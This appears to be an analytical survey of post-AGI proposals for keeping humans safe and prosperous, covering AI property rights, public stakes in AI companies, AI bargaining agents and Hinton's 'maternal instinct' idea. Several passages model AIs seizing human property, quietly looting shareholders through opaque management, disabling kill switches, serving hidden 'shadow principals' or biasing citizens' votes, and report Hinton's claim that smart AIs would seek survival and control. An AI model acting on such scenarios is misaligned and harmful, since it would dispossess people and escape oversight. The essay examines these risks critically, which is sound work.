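The result holds only if both sides expect to trade for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which counts later gains for less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after every trade that the AIs permanently stop needing people. Each side can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is again the better choice. With these payoffs, trading is better only if the chance stays below 6 in 10,000.

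An end date known to both sides would be worse still, because AIs would have no reason to keep the peace after the last trade. Humans would then gain by attacking shortly before that trade, and AIs that expected this would attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. If AIs could predict when human work would become worthless to them, contract rights might stop protecting people well before that date.

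Even in the best case, peace requires trust, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If trading is worth 6,000 to each side, a player should trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to attack. If trading is worth 20,000, that threshold rises to about 94 percent. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate. But they would withhold some rights, such as the right to make unlimited copies or to keep new abilities secret, because an AI that suddenly became much stronger could upset the balance.

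They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. All of this evidence comes from people who could produce things the other side wanted, so it supports the claim only while that remains true of humans and AI.

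Greater AI power wouldn't end the peace immediately. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. If AIs were certain to win, they could still expect only 80 percent, and they might accept a deal that left people with nearly 20 percent. But if they could win while destroying only 1 percent, they would have no reason to leave people with more than 1 percent. People about to lose could make war less rewarding for the AIs by destroying whatever the AIs wanted, as retreating armies burn crops, but only if the AIs couldn't stop them in time.

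### Whether AIs would fear for their own property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that human property could be safe even if nobody wanted to pay for human work. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. In the future he describes, AIs with lasting goals can refuse work, demand wages and own land or shares. Humans no longer own AIs, but they can own the companies that build them, as well as land, chips and other businesses, and live on the income.

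He sees property as the solution to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do, like drivers choosing which side of the road to use. A focal point is the solution everyone expects everyone else to choose. People respect property partly because they expect others to respect it too, and an exception for one group makes everyone else wonder whether they will be next. If AIs took everything from humans, the weaker AIs would have reason to worry, and all AIs would have less reason to work and invest.

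Non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win any war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel secure afterwards. This is part of the explanation, but Alaskans are also citizens who vote, have relatives in other states and produce oil, so the example can't show how safe they would be if none of that were true.

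His example of a government abolishing most property is War Communism. From 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and eliminated private trade. He says in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't account for all of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work they needed. AIs would not lose any labour if they took property only from people who did no work.

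Assadi's own comparison with slavery gives another reason for doubt. He told AXRP that humans could stop owning AIs, just as they stopped owning slaves, and keep everything else. The abolition of American slavery was just, and it cancelled an enormous amount of legal property, mostly without compensation. Other Americans did not conclude that they would lose their houses, because people understood what the new rule covered. AIs might similarly abolish ownership by humans without making their own property seem less secure.

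### The Cherokee, Tasmania and the Mongols

Assadi argues that history contains less total expropriation than people suppose, and that much of it was irrational. Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokee and other tribes to take up modern farming, which needs far less land, and give up the land they no longer used. The Cherokee took up modern farming and adopted a government modelled on the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and forced the Cherokee out. Assadi thinks this hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the wars with them became more costly.

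He may be right about the cost, but the case counts against relying on property rights for protection. The Cherokee had joined much of the American legal and economic system, and they still lost their land. Taking it didn't stop Americans from respecting one another's property. Even Jefferson's plan was harsh. Assadi described it on AXRP as a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left the tribes about 10 percent of their land, and he considers it economically rational, though not necessarily just. If AIs made humans a similar offer, people might survive and even live well, but they would lose most of their share in the long-run future.

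Assadi considers the conquest of Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of in which total expropriation was rational for the conquerors. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its small population had lost much of its technology. The Tasmanians had no central authority that Europeans could negotiate with. Europeans killed many of them in a brief war and moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where most died. Assadi says this case differs from the future he expects because the gap in technology was enormous from the start and the two groups had never shared a system of property. He concludes that humans are in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs appears suddenly.

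Other conquerors took less. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their land throughout British rule. In a story Assadi told on AXRP, the Mongols who conquered China planned to kill the population and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. This story is better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view than for Assadi's, because the Chinese survived by having something to tax. The princes and nobles were also useful, since they made conquered people easier to govern.

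### Whether AIs could keep property for themselves

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why AIs wouldn't simply agree that only those who produce something keep their property. Assadi replied that AI progress would make this rule dangerous for AIs too. If newer systems keep replacing older ones, every AI can expect to become useless one day and will want to keep its savings when it does. If AIs can instead be upgraded forever, he asked, why couldn't people be upgraded too?

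Filan thought that upgrading people would probably be harder than upgrading AIs, because engineers can design an AI to accept upgrades, while the brain did not evolve to accept them. He also doubted that the strongest AIs would need to worry. In one scenario, the best systems do 60 percent of the work and can never become obsolete, while weaker ones do the rest. Assadi suggested that if the best systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the best systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might wreck those computers first, and that small, cheap AIs would still be better suited to simple jobs.

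Assadi is right that an AI facing obsolescence has something in common with a retired person, but AIs could protect themselves by agreeing that any AI keeps its savings for as long as it exists, and that humans have no such right. The line between AIs and humans is much clearer than the line between useful and useless AIs. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide themselves from humans in this way, and expects mixed groups of humans and AIs, or rival groups of AIs, to be just as natural. He also argues that denying AIs any rights would make that division more obvious, because it would give all AIs a common grievance.

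It is possible to say how much fear would be enough. Let *h* be the share of all wealth that humans own, so that AIs own 1 − *h*. If AIs seize the rest, they own everything, but suppose the seizure adds a probability *q* that they later lose it all. Ignoring the cost of fighting, they gain on average only if

1 − *q* > 1 − *h*

which means that *q* must be smaller than *h*. If humans own 10 percent of the world's wealth, AIs gain by taking it unless the seizure adds at least a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If humans own 1 percent, a 1 percent chance is enough to deter them. A shrinking share would therefore make people safer in one respect, because they would have less worth stealing. But if every AI trusts a rule that excludes only humans, *q* is close to zero, and even a small share is at risk.

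The calculation also treats AIs as a group. A single AI might choose differently, because it could keep everything it stole while the damage to confidence fell on everyone. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of starting to expropriate people. If the AIs are independent, the chance that at least one would start is about 39 percent among 100 AIs and about 92 percent among 500. Once one had started, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

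Assadi also compares humans to an ice cream seller on a beach, and advanced AIs to Amazon. The seller doesn't understand Amazon's software or legal structure, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. This shows that a less sophisticated party can be safe if it shares a legal system with a more sophisticated one. But the seller is safe because police officers and judges, who don't work for Amazon, would enforce the law against it. If AIs did all the policing and judging, human owners would depend on the goodwill or self-interest of the same kind of beings that might rob them.

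AIs might also take human property without breaking any law. Someone who owns shares in a company but understands none of its decisions can't easily tell a bad year from theft. AI managers could pay themselves more, sell assets cheaply to a friendly company, or issue new shares that shrink everyone else's stake. Human managers sometimes do this already, but large shareholders, auditors and courts can follow what they are doing, which is mostly what stops them. Human owners might still catch such tricks if they had loyal and capable AI advisers. Otherwise, their ownership would depend on other parties choosing to honour it.

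### The conditions that matter most

Assadi grants that his argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else. Such an AI could run an economy by itself and wouldn't need anyone's trust. Because it would no longer depend on humans, nothing in the theory of property would lead it to honour shares they had issued rather than keep everything. It might spare people out of some slight concern for them, but that protection wouldn't come from property rights.

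The likelihood of an intelligence explosion driven by better software depends partly on a number researchers call *r*, which measures how many times software efficiency doubles each time total past research doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it. But he puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, because AI systems improving themselves that fast would have to rely on existing chips and produce all their own data. He gave this estimate around the start of 2026, when, he noted, the best systems still struggled to book flights. His view that AI will join the economy gradually depends on such gaps in its abilities, and some of them may close quickly.

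His argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly, because they would then not need property, which exists to help parties who can't fully trust each other. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. They could hide what they know, and they might be unable to bind their future selves. Rival AIs could try building a "treaty bot" together, an AI that enforces their agreement, but one side could plant a hidden flaw in it. Neural networks are also too opaque for AIs to prove their intentions just by sharing their code. These are good reasons to doubt perfect coordination, but AIs may not need it to rob people, since human groups have often robbed outsiders while quarrelling among themselves.

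Finally, AIs would have to join the human property system before they were strong enough to ignore it. Someone would have to build AIs that own their wages, and companies have little reason to spend billions of dollars on a worker who is free to leave. Assadi hopes this would push companies to solve alignment, because only an AI that shared its creator's aims would willingly pay back its training costs. Filan pointed out on AXRP that if companies could train AIs to hand over their wages, they could probably train them to do anything else people wanted, and property rights would hardly be needed. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to align while later ones drift away from their makers' values, so property rights would be a backup. As a compromise, he suggested a company could keep a partial stake in each AI's earnings.

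Assadi estimated the chance of extinction or something comparable at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He expects AIs to own most of the world's property either way. He also thinks wars and revolutions will continue and some people will lose what they own, so even on this hopeful view, property rights would protect humanity as a whole better than they would protect any particular owner.

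Neither proposal gives people a say in how AIs run the world. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs may not need political rights. They point out that foreign companies can own property and enforce contracts in countries where they have no vote, and that few governments tax them ruinously, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. Humans might one day be in the position of those companies, and they would be much easier to tax once they had nothing valuable to trade.

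## The case for new ways of sharing wealth and power

If property protects only people who own something, one response is to make sure everyone owns something. People who take this view doubt that loyal AI and existing law will be enough to produce a good outcome. They want governments, companies and citizens to build new institutions while ordinary people still have the power to insist on them. Some proposals would share income and ownership, and others would share decision-making power.

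### Who would own the machines

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing income by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and company shares that would earn most of the income.

| Proposal | What each person gets | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Private owners, whom the state can tax and regulate |
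| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from investments the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines of their own that they can shut down | Citizens, directly |

A basic income is the simplest of these, but it lasts only as long as the state can tax the companies and chooses to keep paying. People disagree about whether rulers would choose to. Shares protect people better if a company moves abroad, because shareholders receive dividends wherever it goes. Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show how far the idea could go. Owners could use the switches to withdraw their machines, as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks to critical infrastructure. Other machines would also do the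 maintenance, so they would have plenty of chances to disconnect the switches.

A government could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People may save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and widespread ownership protects everyone by making it harder for a few owners to dominate the rest.

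Russia's experience in the 1990s supports the first reason. Anna Yelizarova recounts in *The Missing Institution* that the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people knew little about markets and needed cash, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few oligarchs ended up with much of the wealth. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, and she credits public education and a more stable economy. A ban on selling would have prevented the Russian outcome, but someone who can't sell her shares in an emergency has less control over them than an ordinary owner.

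The security of such payments also depends on their legal form. Alaska pays every resident a dividend, typically $1,000 to $2,000 a year, from a fund built on oil revenues, but residents own no part of the fund and the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues, and tribal law protects their claim. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, wants a global fund like this.

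### Windfall pledges and public stakes

A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they exceed a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world output (now about $1.2 trillion a year). The promise costs nothing unless the company becomes richer than any company has ever been, so it may be easiest to obtain early. Yelizarova likes the idea but considers the original version inadequate, because companies can hide, shift or reinvest profits to stay below the threshold. She thinks giving the public shares in companies is harder to evade, provided this happens before it is obvious which companies will become rich.

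Companies have begun to offer shares. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its stock into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agree. The company will own the fund and has not said how it will govern it. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the highest under discussion, the stake would be worth $100 billion, or about $12 for each person on Earth. Elon Musk responded that companies should give shares directly to people, and said SpaceX would give one to "every kid in America". Those 73 million shares would be worth about $11 billion, or roughly half a percent of the company, so the children would have almost no say in running it even if they all voted together.

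Politicians and executives have proposed larger public stakes. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that six leading AI companies each give the US government 5 percent of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value those shares at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and their price rose by 10 percent a year, it would receive about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have no shares left. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund like Norway's, which spends only part of what it earns and now contributes more to the national budget than oil does.

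Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50 percent. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), an essay against the idea, values that stake at $7 trillion. At a return of 5 percent, it would pay each American about $1,000 a year, which would help people who still have other income but would not be enough to live on.

Public stakes in AI companies also give the government a reason to protect them. A state that owns half of them loses money whenever a safety rule lowers their profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A fund that paid citizens through an independent trustee would reduce the government's conflict of interest, but voters who live on AI dividends might still oppose rules that would lower their payments.

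All these national schemes leave out most of the world. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would go to the Global South outside China. Countries that depend on cheap labour could lose their export industries to robots elsewhere and would have no AI companies of their own to tax.

### What a global income would cost

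At the San Diego workshop, Yelizarova said that a proper global basic income would be enormously expensive. Someone replied that even 1 percent of the AI companies would be enough to give everyone on Earth a much better life.

Paying $10,000 a year to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $82 trillion a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so this would take about two-thirds of everything the world now produces. For 1 percent of output to cover the cost, output would have to reach $8,200 trillion, about seventy times its present level. If output grows at a rate *g*, this takes

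ln(8,200 / 120) / ln(1 + *g*) years

which is about sixteen years at 30 percent a year. Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* gives the International Monetary Fund's latest forecasts as 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027. The table shows how the wait changes if people are willing to share more than 1 percent. It assumes a constant population and adjusts for inflation.

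| Share of world output paid out | How much output must grow | Years at 30% growth | Years at 3.2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68-fold | 16 | 134 |
| 5% | 14-fold | 10 | 83 |
| 20% | 3.4-fold | 5 | 39 |

A 1 percent stake in the six companies would currently pay far less than 1 percent of world output. By Hill and Menke's figures, the stake is worth $160 billion. If a global fund sold it, the fund could pay everyone about $20 once. If the fund kept the stake and earned 5 percent on it, it could pay everyone about $1 a year. For the fund to pay everyone $10,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about ten thousand times what they are now.

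So Yelizarova is right about the present and the next several years, though the reply could be right later if AI makes the world economy grow far faster than it ever has. Someone who loses her job in the second of the sixteen years would still have a long wait. During the sixteen years, a global income would have to be smaller, take a much larger share of output, or go to fewer people. Yelizarova proposes starting with the poorest communities and raising the income floor over time. Paying $1,000 a year to the poorest billion people would be politically difficult but affordable today, because it would cost $1 trillion a year, less than 1 percent of present output.

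Growth adjusted for inflation already includes falling prices, so people who think a small share would be enough count the same gain twice when they add, as they often do, that AI will make everything cheaper. If food and medicine become cheaper relative to everything else, $5,000 might buy what $10,000 buys now, but even $10,000 might not be enough if machines bid up the price of land and energy, as Duvenaud expects.

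### Bargaining through AI agents

People with an income can still have no say in what happens around them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes to change this with personal AI agents that bargain with one another. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments impose a general rule instead.

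AI agents could make these costs tiny. Suppose a delivery truck wants to use a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent asks for 60 cents, and thirty other households ask for 3 cents each, so driving through costs $1.50. If a detour costs $1, the truck takes it. If an ambulance needs the street, the agents drop their price to zero. Agents could also organise people who now rarely act together. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming a price for a factory's extra emissions.

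He doesn't want money to settle everything, so each person's agent would have an equal vote on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. The state would set basic rights, enforce contracts and ban anything too dangerous to allow at any price, such as making a new pathogen. It would also give poor people free agents or credits to pay for them. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, to develop agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf.

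Krier acknowledges that the result depends on who starts with which rights. The factory pays residents if they have a right to clean air, but they pay the factory if it has a right to pollute. A poor farmer might also sell his rights cheaply because he needs money now. This problem would be worse in a world without wages, because people with no savings would have little to sell except their rights, and easier bargaining would let them sell those rights faster.

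People can also hold out for more than they need, so even free and instant bargaining can fail when nobody knows what the others would accept. Krier suggests that residents facing a developer each privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software turn these into one offer with the same payment for everyone. He thinks this would make honesty the best policy, but an owner could still gain by bluffing. Suppose all ten owners on a site must agree, nine would accept $10,000, and the tenth wants $50,000. Each owner must then be paid at least $50,000, or $500,000 in total. If the tenth owner correctly guesses that the developer would pay $800,000 in total, she can claim to need $75,000 and get it. Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, which would discourage such bluffs but penalise owners who really love their homes.

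Agents may also differ in quality. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. The employees didn't notice the difference, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

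These were colleagues in one office, and other research finds smaller or opposite effects. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the older GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as a buyer, while the more capable GPT-5.2 earned only $2,059 because it left more for the seller. This is reassuring for the weaker side, but it means a capable agent isn't necessarily the tireless advocate Krier has in mind.

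Giving poor people free AI agents would help only if those agents were about as good as everyone else's. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another remedy, certifying agents so that each deals only with agents of similar ability. That would protect a tenant from a landlord's better agent, unless the landlord could refuse to rent to anyone with a weaker one.

Krier's agents would make most of their deals without their users. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents won 13.7 percent more on average across seven negotiation games when their user took part. A user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference, and consulting the user once at the start produced about half the gain. People could advise their agents on large deals such as their rent, but not on thousands of 3-cent payments.

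Another problem is that an agent may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal agents, but people won't switch if they don't notice a bad deal, and the employees in Anthropic's experiment could not tell that they had a worse agent.

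Krier also concedes that no court can hold the state itself to a bargain, so a government can promise to respect citizens' rights and later break that promise. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make doing so politically damaging. They would reveal the broken promise, but citizens would still need some way to punish the government for it.

### Delegates for citizens

Krier would use the same agents in politics. Each citizen's agent would learn her views, take part in debates and vote on her behalf, or pass her vote to someone she trusts on a particular subject. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation discussed such AI delegates at the July 2025 workshop. A nurse without time to read a transport plan could still have a say in it, and officials could learn her views on the details, not just which party she prefers.

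A few companies would probably supply most of the AI agents that vote for citizens, so a small bias could have a large effect. If one company's agents cast 40 percent of the votes and wrongly switch one in twenty of them to the other side, 2 percent of all votes change sides and the margin moves by 4 points, enough to change the result of many elections. Citizens would have trouble noticing the bias, because an agent that learns someone's views by talking to her also influences those views. Requiring several suppliers would help, as would random checks in which citizens vote on an issue themselves and compare their votes with their agents' votes.

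Even if AI delegates represented people perfectly, somebody would still have to carry out their decisions. A government that controls its own robots could ignore the delegates' votes as easily as it could ignore votes by people.

### Aligning institutions along with AI

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning AI with the companies that run it is not enough. They want AI systems and institutions to be aligned at the same time, with values expressed in a form that both can read. Several of them work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, including Ryan Lowe, who spoke at the July 2025 workshop. Duvenaud is also a co-author.

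Edelman and colleagues think institutions go wrong partly because they record what people want so crudely. Someone might join a social network for meaningful connection, but the recommendation system measures only how long she scrolls, the company tracks the number of daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure captures less of what she wanted than the one before. Edelman and colleagues think the usual alternatives are also too crude, because a ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons for them, and a written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify what counts as help.

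Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", structured records of what people care about and why. In one method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If people begin with a slogan such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice", the model asks what they would pay attention to when deciding what to say to her. They may then name kindness or support, which people on both sides can agree on. Edelman and colleagues hope assistants, markets and regulators could all use these records, so that regulators could keep pace with AI without losing touch with what citizens value.

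A richer record of what people value could help institutions that want to serve people but misunderstand them. It would do less to change a social network that already knows its users want connection but earns more when they scroll. To change that, someone would have to pay or regulate companies according to the record, and companies would then try to influence it. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

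### Making defence cheaper than attack

Each of these arrangements fails if one party can overpower the others. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, therefore wants to speed up technologies that favour defence. Such technologies, including vaccines, clean indoor air and software without security holes, protect people without giving them much power to attack others. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, describes his aim as keeping a world of many independent groups stable.

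The aim is defence dominance, a condition in which holding a resource costs less than seizing it. Suppose an attacker must spend $10 to overcome each $1 of defence. A town that spends $1 million to protect land worth $5 million is then safe from anyone who only wants the land, even an attacker a thousand times richer, because seizing it would cost $10 million. But this doesn't protect the town from an attacker who wants to destroy it and can afford the $10 million.

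The main attraction of this arrangement is that no central authority has to enforce it, but nobody knows whether the most powerful technologies will favour defence. The survey rates this approach the most promising but also identifies a conflict in it. Power stays distributed only if many groups have access to capable AI, and that access makes it easier for one of them to build a weapon. An intelligence explosion might also put one developer so far ahead that the cost ratio no longer matters. Defensive technology would have to keep up with the strongest attacker, and defensive research would have to attract money that could otherwise go to making AI more capable.

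### Communities that people can leave

In some visions of the long run, communities live by different values, and anyone who dislikes their own community may leave. This right of exit prevents a community from trapping people in its idea of utopia, and it gives its rulers a reason to treat members well.

A right to leave a community is only useful if people have somewhere to go, the means to get there, and some knowledge of life elsewhere. A person whose income comes entirely from her community might lose it by leaving. A global dividend would help because she could take it with her. Communities could also design digital minds never to want to leave, however badly their lives go.

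An authority stronger than any community would have to protect people who want to leave. It would have to be able to act everywhere, so nobody could leave its jurisdiction. States play this role today for religious communities and families within their borders. After AGI, the authority might have to restrain groups whose AI systems are far more capable than its own. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds no good account of who would do this. Another danger is that some communities grow faster than the rest until people have little variety left to choose from, even though everyone is free to leave.

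### Keeping options open

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which humanity is likely to reach a very good future, whatever that future is. In viatopia, people would have reduced the risk of extinction, kept anyone from holding power permanently and given themselves time to think. The argument is that people in the past felt sure of moral views that now seem monstrous, so present views probably contain serious mistakes too, and a mistake spread across many star systems might be impossible to correct. People who disagree about what a good future contains could still agree to wait before choosing one.

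People lose little by waiting only if everyone waits. If one group settles distant resources while the others deliberate, there will be much less left to decide about when they finish. So someone must stop early settlers, which takes an authority with enormous reach. According to the survey, the central paradox of such proposals is that making the world safe enough for long deliberation would require people to first decide how to govern the world, use AI and expand into space, which are the decisions they wanted to postpone.

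In the survey's account, MacAskill names no one to enforce his proposal or to decide when the deliberation is over. The survey suggests something like a constitution, which people can amend only with broad agreement. That seems the most plausible model, but if AI systems enforced the constitution, it would be only as secure as their loyalty to it.

### Dividing near and distant resources

A proposal called "stratified utopia" would divide the universe among people with different values. Many people care mostly about their families, their traditions and the places they know. Others, such as utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible, care about the total amount of good and would use distant galaxies to produce it. If the first group got the solar system and the second got nearly everything else, each could have about 99 percent of what it wants.

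Two groups can both gain from dividing resources unequally if they want different things. Suppose one cares only about our solar system and the other wants as many star systems as possible. Our galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, so the second group gives up at most a hundred-billionth of them by leaving the Sun to the first. If they instead split every star system equally, the first group would lose half of the only one it cares about.

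The division fails where people want the same thing. Two religions may claim one holy site, and someone who wants to end suffering everywhere will also object to factory farms on Earth. The proposal lists markets, negotiation, an AI that works out people's considered wishes, and even a ruler with mixed preferences as possible ways to decide who gets what. None of these ensures that the boundary lasts. The groups that receive the distant galaxies would eventually have billions of times the resources of those who stay near Earth, so the boundary would hold only if they enforced it or at least chose to respect it. This would be much safer if defending were easier than attacking over interstellar distances, but nobody knows whether it would be.

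### The missing account of the transition

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* concludes that most positive visions describe an end state but not how to reach it. It argues that the greatest danger comes while AI is becoming powerful but the institutions to share that power don't exist yet. During that period, everyone may expect to benefit from cooperating later but still grab as much as possible first, because the initial shares could become permanent.

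The finding is one author's judgement of a selected literature, almost all from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy. But it fits the long-run frameworks well. Exit rights, viatopia and the division of resources each require an authority that can restrain the strongest party, and that party has the most reason to stop anyone from creating one.

The criticism is less severe for proposals that fit what the survey calls a "generator", a process meant to produce good results without fixing them in advance. A right of exit is a generator, whereas a division of the universe is a "destination", since it succeeds only if people reach that particular arrangement. Supporters of a generator can reasonably decline to describe the world of 2100, but they still have to explain how the process would start and why powerful actors would submit to it.

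The finding applies less to the nearer-term proposals. A government can buy shares in AI companies next year, a city can let agents negotiate over parking, and a laboratory can work on vaccines now. Krier describes such a path, in which people first trust agents with an office thermostat or household chores, and later with city planning. It is harder to get from these beginnings to an arrangement that constrains anyone powerful. An agent that settles parking disputes threatens nobody, but one that could veto a data centre would threaten the centre's owners, who could lobby against the agent. Anthropic's fund and Musk's shares similarly transfer some wealth but almost no control.

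The order of the steps therefore matters. Citizens can demand voting shares, independent trustees and a legal right to an agent of their own while strikes and votes still give them leverage. Trammell and Ho expect technology to keep creating ways to give people control over machines, but they warn that the politically feasible options may begin to shrink. A pause in AI development would give people more time to use those options. Without a pause, under a plan that shares income first and leaves ownership for later, people would have to negotiate for control after losing most of their bargaining power.

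## The case that humans could be well cared for without being in charge

People could lose most of their bargaining power and still live well if whoever held the power cared about them, just as most children live well under parents they can't overrule. On this view, human interests can be respected without human control, as long as the stronger party cares about the right things and continues to do so.

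### Parents, mothers and babies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, presented a version of this idea in a keynote at the July 2025 workshop. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he expects future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, and thinks people should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations like those between parent and child. When an audience member asked how to start such love and care, Ngo named no mechanism in the reply Schaeffer recorded. He said that an earlier version of his vision was an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted, and that fitting modern egalitarianism into it was new. His model doesn't yet explain what would make the stronger party maintain a healthy relationship.

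*'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a speech by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Hinton warned that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. Instead of trying to dominate such systems, he would give them something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. He says a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

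In Hinton's model, a built-in impulse makes the mother care. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution did a great deal to shape this impulse, so that a mother can't bear to hear her baby cry. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code, but in October 2026 Hinton argued that it would leave the impulse alone. He compared it to a mother who may wish she could sleep through the crying but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026).

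If AI systems had a maternal instinct towards people, their tendency to protect their aims, which makes misaligned systems dangerous, would work in people's favour. This argument covers deliberate changes to the instinct but not accidental ones, and it assumes that engineers can create the instinct in the first place. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do this. He also expects only "most" AI mothers to keep the instinct. In a Toronto talk covered by BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he said that caring AIs would have to protect people from rogue ones, which they could do only if they were stronger.

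A baby also has very limited control over its mother: it can get her out of bed, but it can't decide where the family lives. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described AI mothers who want people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential". People in their care would survive and be looked after, and might have a good deal of freedom in private life, but they would have little say in larger decisions. Unlike babies, who grow up, people living beside a superintelligence would stay dependent unless it made them far more capable.

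### Acting on what people would want

A guardian that cares about people still has to know what is good for them. A baby's needs are fairly simple, but adults disagree about religion, family and how to live, and they often ask for things they later regret. As a solution, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI act on what people would want under better conditions.

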